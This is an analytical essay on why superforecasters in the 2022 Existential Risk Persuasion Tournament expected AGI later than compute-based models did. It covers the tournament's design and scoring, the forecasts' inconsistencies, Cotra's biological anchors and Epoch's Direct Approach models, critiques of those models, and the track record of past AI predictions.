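# Why superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament expected AGI later than compute-based models did

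## What was the tournament, and what dates did the superforecasters give?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting competition that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants estimated how likely nuclear war, engineered diseases, artificial intelligence (AI) and other dangers were to kill a large part of humanity by 2030, 2050 or 2100. Some were superforecasters, people who had answered short-run questions very accurately in the Good Judgment Project, an earlier set of government-funded forecasting tournaments. The others were experts whom FRI had recruited for their knowledge of some existential risk.

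Several of the questions asked when AI would reach a given level of ability. The most debated level is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do the whole range of human intellectual work. Compute-based models estimate how much computing power, or "compute", it would take to train such a system, and then the year in which somebody could afford that much. The superforecasters put advanced AI later than these models did, and later than the experts in the tournament did. FRI also had the participants write down their arguments, so their reasons are unusually well documented. How far that record can be trusted depends on how FRI ran the tournament and exactly what it asked.

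### Who took part, and how the four months ran

Karger described the recruiting in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The superforecasters came from Tetlock's earlier work and had, over a year or two, given very accurate answers to questions such as who would win a foreign election or what the price of gold would be. To find experts, FRI wrote to people in academic laboratories, industry and think tanks, and asked its own contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and research assistants sorted the experts from the rest. FRI took more AI specialists than climate specialists because more of the questions were about AI.

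Karger calls the experts a convenience sample, since they were people who wanted to spend four months on the tournament, not a random draw of experts. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism community, where worry about advanced AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A reader quoted these figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's full report in a comment on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The gap between the two groups' dates may therefore partly reflect who volunteered, as well as what each group knew.

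Posts from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) give different splits of the 169 participants between superforecasters and experts. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, as does Hadshar (2023), *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a post written with FRI. FRI's post on biological risk, written with Bridget Williams, gives 89 superforecasters. The count of 89 is probably right, because 78 superforecasters filled in an unpaid survey after the tournament, and a commenter under FRI's announcement puts the dropout rate among superforecasters at 19%. If there had been only 80, all but two would have answered the survey, including a dozen or more who had already quit. The discrepancy doesn't affect the AI forecasts, because FRI reports separately how many people answered each question.

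The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone. FRI then put them into separate teams of superforecasters and of experts from all the fields, and asked them to revise. In the third stage it merged these teams, and superforecasters and experts debated each other and revised again. Finally, each team saw other teams' forecasts and could update once more. Participants explained their forecasts at every stage, and Karger puts the resulting text at more than five million words. Everyone had to answer the questions on existential risk itself. Each person also got a random subset of 45 other questions and could volunteer for more, which is presumably why only a few dozen people answered the questions on AI dates.

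*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially moved the other's views, despite four months of discussion and incentives to share the best arguments. The paper suggests that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more as the prospect of being proved wrong became more distant. Participants who commented on FRI's announcement gave more practical explanations. One recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten the details, and that his team was about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another doubted that a thread of written comments could convey such complicated arguments. Karger, who read the discussions as an administrator, thought some were of very high quality, while others reminded him of two ten-year-olds arguing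 about something they did not understand.

The superforecasters' estimates of AI dates converged during the tournament. Hadshar reports that the standard deviation of their median estimates for the arrival of advanced AI fell by 38%, while among the AI specialists it rose by 35%. On the other main AI question, the superforecasters' spread fell by 42% and the specialists' roughly tripled, though only five specialists answered. The superforecasters may have converged because they learned from each other or because they merely deferred to each other.

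### Paying for answers that nobody can check yet

Forecasting tournaments usually pay for accuracy using a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they actually believe. The standard example is the Brier score. If a forecaster believes an event has probability *q* and reports *p*, the penalty is (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it does not. The expected penalty, *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², is smallest when *p* = *q*, so reporting a higher or lower probability reduces the forecaster's expected payment.

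FRI could use a rule of this kind for short-run questions, and it held back part of its grant to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030. The rule doesn't work for a question about 2100, because hardly anyone will change a forecast for ten dollars at the end of the century. For such questions FRI used reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had described shortly before the tournament in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022). Organisers put skilled forecasters in separate groups and pay each forecaster for predicting the other group's median forecast. That median, *m*, replaces the unknown outcome in the formula above, so the penalty becomes (*p* − *m*)² and forecasters get feedback within days.

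Under this rule, forecasters do best by reporting their expectation of *m*. That matches their honest best guess about the world only if they think the other group is also trying hard and is skilled. Karger and colleagues therefore want highly accurate forecasters on both sides, and rules that discourage collusion and lazy guessing. Karger remarks that a person asked to predict what a random passer-by thinks about a difficult subject would do well to answer 50%.

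There is some evidence that reciprocal scoring works on questions whose answers can be checked. Karger describes an experiment in which his team split 1,500 members of the public into three groups of 500. One group gave its opinions on short-run questions, another earned money for accuracy under a proper scoring rule, and the third earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. Both paid groups beat the unpaid one, and they did about equally well. But these questions were resolved quickly, and superforecasters had a proven record on questions of that sort. Neither is true of questions about AI in 2060. If the group being predicted shares a mistake, reciprocal scoring rewards other people for repeating it.

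Hadshar presents the tournament's forecasts as the first incentivised forecasts of AI timelines from superforecasters. But Karger says that on the long-run questions about existential risk, participants first stated their own beliefs, for which nobody paid them, and then predicted what the superforecasters and domain experts would say, for which FRI did pay. The published medians are mostly medians of the unpaid beliefs. If the questions on AI dates followed the same pattern, the superforecasters' year for advanced AI is also an unpaid opinion.

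The blogger Scott Alexander argued in *The Extinction Tournament* that this matters less than it seems. He thinks that at some point one has to trust reasonable people with good records to be honest when they have no incentive either way. He adds that with probabilities as low as those in the tournament, optimising an answer for a little extra money or credit is hardly worth the trouble. That applies better to a 1% forecast than to a median year, where a fourteen-year difference between groups is more than a small adjustment.

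### Whose reasons the rationales record

FRI also offered bonuses to participants who both wrote explanations that others found persuasive and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. The bonuses were meant to reward explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Each team also wrote a rationale summarizing the main arguments its members had made for their various forecasts. Hadshar's account of the case for earlier and later dates draws on these rationales.

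From the third stage on, every team contained both superforecasters and experts, so each team's rationale is a joint document. The quotations that Hadshar prints carry a team number but no author. Many of them summarize a disagreement, reporting that some forecasters stressed recent progress while others gave it less weight. A sentence from a rationale therefore can't be treated as the superforecasters' reason without more evidence. The rationales do contain the arguments for late dates that circulated among the participants, most of whom, on the AI questions, were superforecasters.

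The arguments for late dates probably came mainly from superforecasters. Between 32 and 34 of them answered the question on advanced AI, against 23 or 24 experts, and their median dates were later throughout. The same commenter gives a 51% dropout rate among experts, which left fewer experts on the mixed teams. Some experts also gave late dates, though, and an expert may well have supplied the technical objections that superforecasters adopted. The prizes are another complication, because participants who are paid to persuade have a motive to write the argument most likely to convince a reader, which may not be the one that convinced them.

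### The questions and the forecasts

Question 44, the advanced AI question, asked when "the first unified AI system" to meet four criteria would be "trained, tested, and publicly known of". The system had to

- reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which a judge who is trying to expose the machine talks with it for two hours;
- answer questions across diverse fields of expertise with high competency;
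- show high competency on the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less.

Because the system must be "unified", it has to pass all four tests itself, so the date is that of the last test to be passed. A collection of specialised programs that each pass one test would not count. The list does not require the system to do a job, be cheap or have any effect on the economy.

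Question 51, the Bostrom question, asks whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of machine superintelligence, will have affirmed by 2030, 2050 or 2100 that AGI exists. Forecasters have to predict both what AI will be able to do and whether Bostrom will call it AGI.

The table gives the median answers Hadshar reports. The "all experts" column includes the AI specialists, whom FRI calls domain experts, and specialists in nuclear weapons, disease and general existential risk. The number of respondents varies within a cell because some people skipped part of a question.

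| Question | Superforecasters | All experts | Domain experts (AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI: median year (90% interval) | 2060 (2035–2120) | 2046 (2029–2097) | 2046 (2029–2100) |
| *Respondents* | 32–34 | 23–24 | 9 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46.0% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85.0% | 87.0% |
| *Respondents* | 27–32 | 12–15 | 5 |

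The superforecasters gave advanced AI a 5% chance of arriving by 2035 and a 5% chance of arriving after 2120. The experts' median of 2046 falls well inside that wide range. On the Bostrom question, the two groups' forecasts differ most in the middle of the century and are closer by 2100. The superforecasters thought AGI was likely in the long run, giving a 75% chance that Bostrom would announce it by 2100, but they expected it later than the experts did. The domain experts' figures call for caution because there were only nine experts, so the median is one person's answer.

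From November 2022 to February 2023, FRI ran a closing survey, in which participants were unpaid and did not discuss the questions with each other. This time it asked directly about AGI and transformative AI (TAI). The survey defined AGI as any scenario in which cheap AI systems can fully substitute for human labour, or in which AI brings about a comparably profound transformation. It defined TAI as any scenario in which the world's real output in one year exceeds 115% of its highest level in any earlier year. This is a very demanding condition, since the world economy normally grows by around 3% a year. The survey also repeated the tournament's growth question, which did not mention AI. The number of respondents is in brackets.

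| Question | Superforecasters | All experts | Domain experts (AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070 | 13% (78) | 25% (59) | 20% (23) |
| TAI by 2070 | 3.8% (78) | 16% (58) | 15% (23) |
| Output 15% above its previous peak by 2100, closing survey | 3% (78) | 10% (58) | 5% (23) |
| The same question in the tournament, among those who also took the survey | 2.75% (34) | 16.9% (10) | 25% (5) |

### Answers that do not fit together

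In the tournament, the median superforecaster expected advanced AI by 2060. In a survey a few months later, the median superforecaster gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070. The forecasts on the Bostrom question fall between these two. Interpolating linearly between 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100 gives about 42% by 2070, roughly three times the survey's figure, though both questions use the term AGI.

Much of the difference between these dates could come from how the questions were worded. The four tests measure performance in a two-hour conversation, an examination, a programming interview and a video game, whereas the survey's AGI has to replace human workers cheaply and completely. A person can consistently expect AI to pass the tests in 2060 and take decades more to replace workers fully. Hadshar likewise interprets the numbers as showing that the superforecasters treated advanced AI as the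 lower bar. They thought the step from AGI to explosive growth was so large because of obstacles outside the laboratory. Wording explains the gap with the Bostrom question less well, unless the superforecasters expected Bostrom to announce AGI long before cheap machines could do everyone's work.

The people who answered also differed. FRI found that those who took the survey had not given unusual answers in the tournament. Their median for advanced AI was again 2060, and their figures for the Bostrom question were almost unchanged. But this check covers only people who had answered those questions in the tournament. The survey's 13% comes from 78 superforecasters, of whom at most 34 had answered the tournament's question on advanced AI. If those who answered it were more interested in AI and more impressed by it than the rest, that alone would lower the survey's figure. Hadshar gives no survey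 medians for the superforecasters who answered both, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Incentives seem the weakest explanation for the survey's later dates. The tournament and the unpaid survey asked an identical question about growth by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2.75% in the tournament and 3% in the survey. If discussion and prizes had affected their answers, the two figures should differ more. The experts' answers did shift, from 16.9% to 10%, but only ten experts had answered the question in the tournament. News at the time can't explain the later dates either. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while the survey was open, and any effect it had should have made forecasts earlier.

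None of this resolves the worst contradiction, which is within the survey itself. The superforecasters' median probability was 3.8% for TAI by 2070, where TAI means growth above the 15% threshold, but only 3% for growth above the same threshold by 2100. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the second probability should be at least as high as the first. Taking medians did not cause the discrepancy. If each of the 78 had given the later date at least as high a probability as the earlier one, the median for the later date would also have been at least as high, so some of them must have contradicted themselves.

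For the superforecasters the discrepancy is less than one percentage point. It is larger for the experts, who gave 16% by 2070 but 10% by 2100, and larger still for the AI specialists, who gave 15% and 5%. The most likely cause is the label. A question headed "transformative AI" prompts people to imagine powerful machines and judge how plausible they are, while a bare question about world output makes them think of the history of economic growth, in which nothing of the kind has happened.

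Respondents also sounded more confident about AGI when they ticked a box than when they wrote down a percentage. The survey asked how far they agreed that AGI will arise within the next 50 years, that is, by the end of 2072. About 38% of superforecasters agreed or strongly agreed, but only about 26% had put the probability of AGI by 2070 at one half or more. Among experts, the shares were 61% and 36%. The two extra years cannot account for these gaps.

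The 2060 date is for the four tests, not for AGI itself. Estimates of the probability of AGI by 2070 range from 13% to around 42%, depending on who answered and what counted as AGI. But on every question in both the tournament and the survey, the median superforecaster gave AI a later date or a lower probability than the median expert did. The rationales are more useful for explaining this gap than for explaining any particular year.

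It is unclear whether the superforecasters' record on short-run questions should count in their favour here. Hadshar notes that there is little evidence that their skill carries over to technical subjects, distant dates or unprecedented events. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's review of the 38 questions that had resolved, found that the superforecasters in particular had underestimated AI progress.

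### Other dates from the same period

Cotra, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published her biological anchors model in 2020. It estimates the compute needed to train TAI by comparison with brains and evolution. Her median date for TAI was 2050 at first, and by 2022 she had moved it to 2040. She defines TAI as software with at least as profound an impact as the Industrial Revolution, which is a much higher bar than the XPT's four tests, so the 20-year gap between her date and the superforecasters' 2060 understates the disagreement. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, the median on 31 October 2022, the day the tournament closed, was 2028 for a weak form of AGI and 2040 for a strong one. The XPT's tests are harder than the weak definition and easier than the strong one, so the superforecasters' date was 20 to 32 years later than Metaculus's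 for a comparable event. In January 2023 Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with a strong record, gave AGI a 31% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 63% chance by 2050, so skill at short-run forecasting does not by itself produce late dates. Three surveys of machine learning researchers between 2017 and 2019 had medians as late as the superforecasters' or later, at 2060, 2061 and 2068, for machines that outperform people at every task.

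Cotra's forecast is the easiest of these to break down, because it comes from a model with separate inputs. The superforecasters forecast some of the same inputs in the tournament, and FRI's post *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that they expected TAI even later than their forecasts of those inputs would imply.

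## What does a compute-requirement model assume?

Forecasters can't date transformative AI by extrapolating a measured trend directly to it, so they have to use a proxy. Compute-requirement models, such as Cotra's, use the year when the compute needed to train it becomes affordable.

### The calculation

Three factors determine how much training a developer can buy in a given year:

effective compute = dollars spent on the largest training run × FLOP per dollar × gain in algorithmic efficiency

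A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and a training run is the computation that produces a model. The last factor measures improvements in training methods. If researchers learn to reach the same performance with half as many FLOP, the gain is 2. Effective compute is therefore the number of FLOP a training run would have needed to reach the same performance with the methods of some base year.

The forecaster compares each year's effective compute with a training requirements distribution, which assigns probabilities to the amounts of compute that might be enough to train transformative AI with the base year's methods. The probability that transformative AI is affordable by a given year is the share of that distribution at or below the year's effective compute.

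As an example with invented numbers, suppose that in 2030 the largest run costs $1 billion, a dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOP, and methods are ten times as efficient as in the base year. Effective compute is then 10⁹ × 10¹⁸ × 10 = 10²⁸ FLOP. Suppose also that the requirement lies between 10²⁶ and 10³⁶ FLOP, with each tenfold step equally likely. Two of the ten steps lie below 10²⁸, so the probability for 2030 is 20%. If each of the three factors grows tenfold by 2040, effective compute reaches 10³¹ FLOP, the probability rises to 50%, and 2040 is the median date.

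Because the factors multiply, a tenfold shortfall in any of them has the same effect. If spending stays at $1 billion, the probability for 2040 is 40%. If the requirement is a thousand times higher, between 10²⁹ and 10³⁹, the probability for 2040 is 20%. The higher requirement causes a ten-year delay because effective compute in the example grows a thousandfold in a decade.

### The biological anchors model

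*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, if researchers had roughly two to five years to work out the design. Cotra imagines a model that learns new skills about as efficiently as a person does. It could replace workers across much of the economy, or speed up research far more than tenfold.

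Her main estimates start from the human brain, which she takes to perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She assumes a transformative model would need about ten times that, to allow for the cruder designs of 2020. Training then costs

training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds of experience per example × number of examples

The number of examples rises with the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Cotra calls the seconds per example the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience the model needs before anyone can tell whether it did well. This is a second or less for predicting the next word of a text, but could be months for learning an unfamiliar job. Cotra suspects that a long horizon may be necessary because evolution selected human learning ability over generations that lasted months or years. She calls the horizon her biggest source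 of uncertainty and finds everything from one second to several years plausible.

Cotra tries the formula on a smaller problem, a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. She assumes a brain somewhere between a bee's and a mouse's, with 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per second, and one hour of play per example. She estimates the number of examples as 1,700 times the parameter count raised to the power 0.8, or about 65 billion. Multiplying the compute per example by the number of examples gives about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost $200 million at 2020 prices. Cotra therefore finds it unsurprising that nobody had yet built such a model.

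The same test counts against another of Cotra's anchors, the genome anchor, which assumes that a transformative model needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. A mouse's genome is about the same size, so under this assumption the game-learning model would have cost a little over $2 million. Cotra doubts the assumption because researchers had tried and failed to build models that pick up complex new skills quickly.

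The table lists all six anchors, from the lowest requirement to the highest.

| Anchor | What it takes from biology | Median requirement (FLOP, 2020 methods) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a brain does in its first 32 years or so | 10²⁸ |
| Neural network, short horizon | The brain's computing speed; about 32 seconds per example | 10³¹ |
| Genome | The brain's computing speed, the genome's size; several years per example | 3 × 10³³ |
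| Neural network, medium horizon | The brain's computing speed; about 9 hours per example | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Neural network, long horizon | The brain's computing speed; about a year per example | 10³⁸ |
| Evolution | The computation done by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

The medians span thirteen orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Cotra weights the anchors to combine them, with the most weight on the three neural network hypotheses. According to *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, the six anchors together get 90% of the weight. The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all of them are far too low.

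To estimate how much training compute will be affordable, the model assumes that spending and efficiency rise at a steady rate and then level off. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that Cotra starts from a $1 billion training run in 2025 and has spending double about every two years until 2040. Growth then slows until spending reaches 1% of the largest economy's GDP, after which it rises with GDP, at 3% a year. Cotra derives the 1% limit by assuming that a country would spend 1% of GDP a year on a project for five years, and that the whole project would cost five times as much as its final training run. The model also assumes that the price of compute halves every two and a half years.

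Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress on a study by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to between two and three and a half years, depending on the anchor, and capped the total gain. She reasoned that researchers can optimise directly for an image benchmark but not for a system nobody has built.

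With these inputs, the model gives about an 8% chance that the necessary compute is affordable by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The probability grows more slowly late in the century because spending and efficiency have levelled off by then, while the highest compute requirements in the distribution are still unaffordable.

### The Direct Approach model

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* (2023) keeps this structure, and users can adjust each part. The main difference is that Epoch infers the compute requirement from scaling laws instead of from brains and genomes. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to past training runs, that relate a language model's size and training data to how well it predicts human text.

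A language model's prediction error has two parts. One is irreducible because human writing is partly unpredictable. The other measures how far the model's text differs from human text, and under the scaling laws it shrinks as compute grows. This second part equals the average evidence each word gives an ideal judge trying to tell the two kinds of text apart, so the judge needs more words as it shrinks. A judge who needs 5 units of evidence would take about 500 words to identify the machine at 0.01 units per word, and about 5,000 at 0.001.

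Epoch assumes that if judges cannot distinguish a model's work from an expert's over the length of, say, a scientific paper, the model is as competent as the expert at that task. It adjusts for human judges being worse than ideal ones. The resulting compute estimate is better read as an upper bound than a best guess, because a model might be able to do the work well before it could pass for a scientist at that length. *A proposed method for forecasting AI* (2023), an early statement of the idea, put the compute requirement at 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP with 2022 methods, and the upper bound at 10⁴⁰. The central range covers Cotra's short- and medium-horizon anchors, although the two methods share almost none of their reasoning.

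Hadshar reports that Epoch's default settings give a median date of 2036 for transformative AI and a 70% chance of it by 2050. Much of the gap from Cotra's dates probably comes from the growth rates. Epoch assumes algorithms improve by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while Cotra's halving times imply a factor of 1.2 to 1.4. Epoch takes its rates from historical trends and warns that the outputs illustrate what extrapolation implies, not what its staff believe overall.

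### Five premises

Both models depend on the same five premises:

1. Training transformative AI takes a finite amount of compute, and forecasters can estimate it well enough to be useful.
2. Compute is the binding constraint. With enough of it, known methods and ordinary refinements would do, so researchers are not waiting for a breakthrough.
3. Developers keep spending more on their largest training runs.
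4. Chips keep getting cheaper per FLOP, and algorithms keep getting more efficient.
5. Transformative AI arrives at roughly the time when somebody can afford to train it.

A forecaster can accept the models' numbers for spending and hardware and still expect AGI very late, if they doubt that compute is what's missing or that AGI would be built soon after it became affordable. A forecaster who accepts that compute is enough can still arrive at a late date by assuming only that compute grows slowly.

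Cotra's model is informative only for people who at least partly accept that compute is the main constraint. A commenter on *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post in which she released her report, argued that people who think data is the bottleneck can still use the model. They would move most of the probability to very high compute requirements and replace the trend in algorithms with a trend in data collection. This is formally correct, but the commenter concedes that it makes the outputs more boring. The estimates from brains and scaling laws would no longer affect the date, which would only restate the forecaster's view about data.

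### Cotra's own qualifications

Cotra was more cautious about her numbers than many of her readers were. In her post, she called them "very much in flux" and asked people not to circulate the key graphs on social media. She described her hardware forecast as the least robust in the report, and unreliable after 2040. She spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component.

She also uses the date when the compute becomes affordable as an estimate of when transformative AI will arrive. In an interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she acknowledged that a lack of suitable data or training environments could delay it beyond that date. A model that leaves out these delays probably overstates the chance of transformative AI in the near term, when developers would have had the least time to prepare.

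In the far term, the model probably errs in the other direction. Cotra lists several ways researchers might shorten the horizon, such as rewarding behaviour that people expect to pay off later, or training a model on short reasoning steps and chaining them together. She thinks these are more likely to work in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020, and says a more accurate version of the model would make short horizons more probable over time, which the published version does not do. The model also cannot include a new approach that needs little compute but that nobody has thought of yet, and somebody is more likely to find one as time passes.

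### Are the biological anchors informative?

The main objection came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, in a dialogue published in 2021. Scott Alexander summarised it in 2022 in *Biological Anchors*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. In Alexander's paraphrase, Yudkowsky argues that a machine runs a specific algorithm, and there is no reason to expect it to be about as efficient as the algorithms in brains. He considers evolution an even worse guide, because researchers designing a system and worms eating other worms are such different processes that the compute used by one is no basis for estimating the compute needed by the other.

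In the dialogue, Yudkowsky has Open Philanthropy reply that this is why the model includes a term for algorithmic progress. Yudkowsky doesn't think a smooth efficiency trend can represent a paradigm change. In 1900 nobody could build an aeroplane at any price, and by 1920 people could. The imagined Open Philanthropy adds that the same method would also have predicted AGI around 2050 if used in earlier years. In Alexander's account, Yudkowsky answers that someone will publish a biological estimate putting AGI 30 years away even when it is two years away.

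Defenders replied that much of this attacks claims Cotra did not make, in particular that transformative AI must come about in the way the anchors describe. Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard, but argued in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method is useful for limiting the range of reasonable dates. If even a wasteful imitation of evolution would become affordable, a very late date is harder to defend. In his lay summary, Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, he says the many assumptions make the method less reliable but still rates it the most informative forecast he knows.

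Even the claim that the model sets bounds is open to doubt. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) accepts that Cotra's claims are modest but questions whether the model should narrow anyone's uncertainty by much. An upper bound from evolution holds only if compute can substitute for understanding and growth continues for long enough. The superforecasters gave transformative AI by 2070 a 3.8% chance, which is hard to reconcile with that bound, so they must have doubted at least one of these conditions.

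How to combine the anchors is also disputed. The economist David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020, and *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* gives his main criticism as the report's "ecumenical" approach, in which Cotra adds up weighted hypotheses without choosing between them. A commenter under that post pointed to the usual Bayesian rule for two normally distributed estimates of one quantity, which produces a weighted average. Suppose two equally uncertain estimates centre on 10²⁸ and 10⁴¹ FLOP. Treating them as rival hypotheses leaves half the probability near each value, while treating them as noisy measurements of the same number gives a single narrower peak around 10³⁴·⁵. Cotra's procedure is more cautious and suits anchors that can't all be right.

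Alexander returned to the dispute in 2026 with the Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which argues that most of the structure of Cotra's model held up. Progress since 2020 has come largely from more compute, researchers have been able to measure algorithmic improvements as a multiplier on compute, and no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky described has occurred. Alexander nevertheless thinks a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible, mainly because Cotra set algorithmic progress far too low. When John Crox put newer growth rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 successor model, its date for AGI moved to 2030.

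The 2030 date gives the framework only limited support. It matches what many forecasters in 2026 believe, but AGI has not arrived to confirm it. The date also came from correcting the growth rates, so it is not evidence that the anchors themselves were right.

Alexander defends the anchors by saying that the extremes cancel out. If the model keeps only the brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days, its dates barely change. Critics answer that extremes produced by a bad method don't become harmless because they offset each other, and that the same method produced the middle estimates. They add that the evolution estimate consists almost entirely of computation by nematodes, tiny worms with no obvious bearing on how hard it is to design a mind. A rough calculation can still be useful with several errors of a factor of two, but not with one step that is wrong by an unknown amount. This objection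 seems right about the evolution anchor but is weaker against the brain anchors, because the brain is at least a system of known size that has general intelligence.

The evidence on horizons is also less decisive than Alexander suggests. He says the short-horizon anchor is ruled out because METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, finds that models can already do most tasks that take people seconds. But METR measures how long a task takes a human, while Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience in each training example. A model trained largely to predict the next word can complete tasks that take people hours. Cotra suggested that skills learned over short horizons might carry over to longer ones, so METR's results may support short training horizons.

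Alexander and his critics also disagree about whether the sudden improvement around 2024, when developers began letting models compute for longer before answering, was the kind of shift Yudkowsky predicted. Alexander thinks it was too small and affected a quantity Cotra was not measuring. The critics reply that it changed the relationship between compute and ability, which the model relies on. Yudkowsky's conclusion has so far held up better than his reason for it. He expected AGI before 2050 because he thought either deep learning would succeed quickly or someone would find a replacement, and Alexander thinks deep learning did succeed quickly.

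The slower compute grows, the more years a disagreement about the compute requirement adds to the AGI date. The medians of the three neural network anchors span seven orders of magnitude. Effective compute would take about 13 years to grow that much at the 3.6-fold annual rate Alexander attributes to Cotra's model, and about seven years at the 10.7-fold rate he reports for recent years. The superforecasters expected spending to grow and hardware to improve much more slowly than Cotra did, so the same difference in the requirement would move their AGI date by more years than hers.

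## How did the record of past AI predictions push their dates later?

One argument for late dates in the team rationales was that researchers have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s and many of their dates have passed without it, so a careful forecaster should be wary of anyone who says it is close. This argument applies to Cotra's compute-based model as much as to a guess, because it doesn't depend on her figures for brains or chips.

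### What the teams wrote

In the rationales that Hadshar quotes, Team 341 said its members disagreed widely about the advanced AI question. Some projected forward from the impressive models of the previous year or two and had median dates within a decade. Others took a "long view", noting that the idea of AI was about 75 years old and that many optimists since then had failed to allow for the difficulties. The team also thought that experts tend to be too optimistic about how fast their own field will develop.

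Team 340 accused AI experts and enthusiasts of "extreme optimism". Teams 336 and 337 cited the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. Team 337 pointed to his predictions for 2019, though it added that past predictions have not always been too optimistic. It also reported a claim that Metaculus is biased towards optimism about technology. Team 342 wanted to give less weight to people who expect AGI soon, and reported an argument that Yudkowsky in particular has a record of wrong predictions.

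Some evidence suggests that the optimism of past AI predictions affected the superforecasters' forecasts. On the Bostrom question, Team 337 cited this optimism as a reason for probabilities close to 0% for 2030, 15–40% for 2050 and around 70% for 2100. The superforecasters' medians were close to these figures. That doesn't prove they reasoned this way, but people with typical superforecaster views were evidently using the argument.

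Some rationales also gave evidence against pushing the dates later. Team 343 wrote that machine learning researchers had recently been reaching milestones sooner than expected, and thought a system might pass the XPT's four tests as early as the late 2020s. Team 341 reported that the Metaculus median for weak AGI had moved six years closer during 2022, that the median for the stronger version had moved fifteen years closer in a few months, and that Cotra had moved her own date earlier. These changes of opinion show that forecasters had been surprised, but not that the new dates are right.

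Team 341's other example is weaker than it looks. The team said that the median timeline in surveys of AI researchers had shortened by eight years since 2016. The median date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, or 45 years away, and 2059 in the 2022 survey, or 37 years away. The date moved two years earlier, and the other six years are the time that passed between the surveys.

The teams disagreed about which forecasters had a bad record. Team 341 suggested deferring somewhat to Cotra, Kurzweil and Metaculus, and said Metaculus had a solid record of accuracy.

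### How the old predictions fared

Team 336 was wrong to list Kurzweil among people whose claims about imminent AGI had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, quote his consistent prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, which was still seven years away during the tournament. The predictions he missed for 2019 count against his judgement, but they were about the state of technology on the way to that point.

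Muehlhauser (2016), a study for Open Philanthropy, traced many of the famous early AI predictions to their original sources. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress by 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to around 1994. Good had reasoned from the brain of a small lizard up to that of a human baby, so at least one forecast based on biological comparison had failed long before Cotra made hers. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, expected researchers to substantially solve the problem of AI within a generation.

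But Muehlhauser also found that people commonly exaggerate the hype of those years. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article was unreliable. It called Alan Turing "Ronald", for example. The earliest survey Muehlhauser knew of, from 1972, asked 67 British and American computer scientists when machines would reach adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50. By the end of the tournament in 2022, the dates given by nearly three-fifths of them had passed, but the largest group had not been proved wrong.

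Muehlhauser dates the peak of AI hype to 1956–1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because they had learned from the earlier failures. A second wave of excitement in the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. If researchers have already become more cautious, superforecasters who push researchers' dates later because of the optimism of the 1960s are correcting the same error twice.

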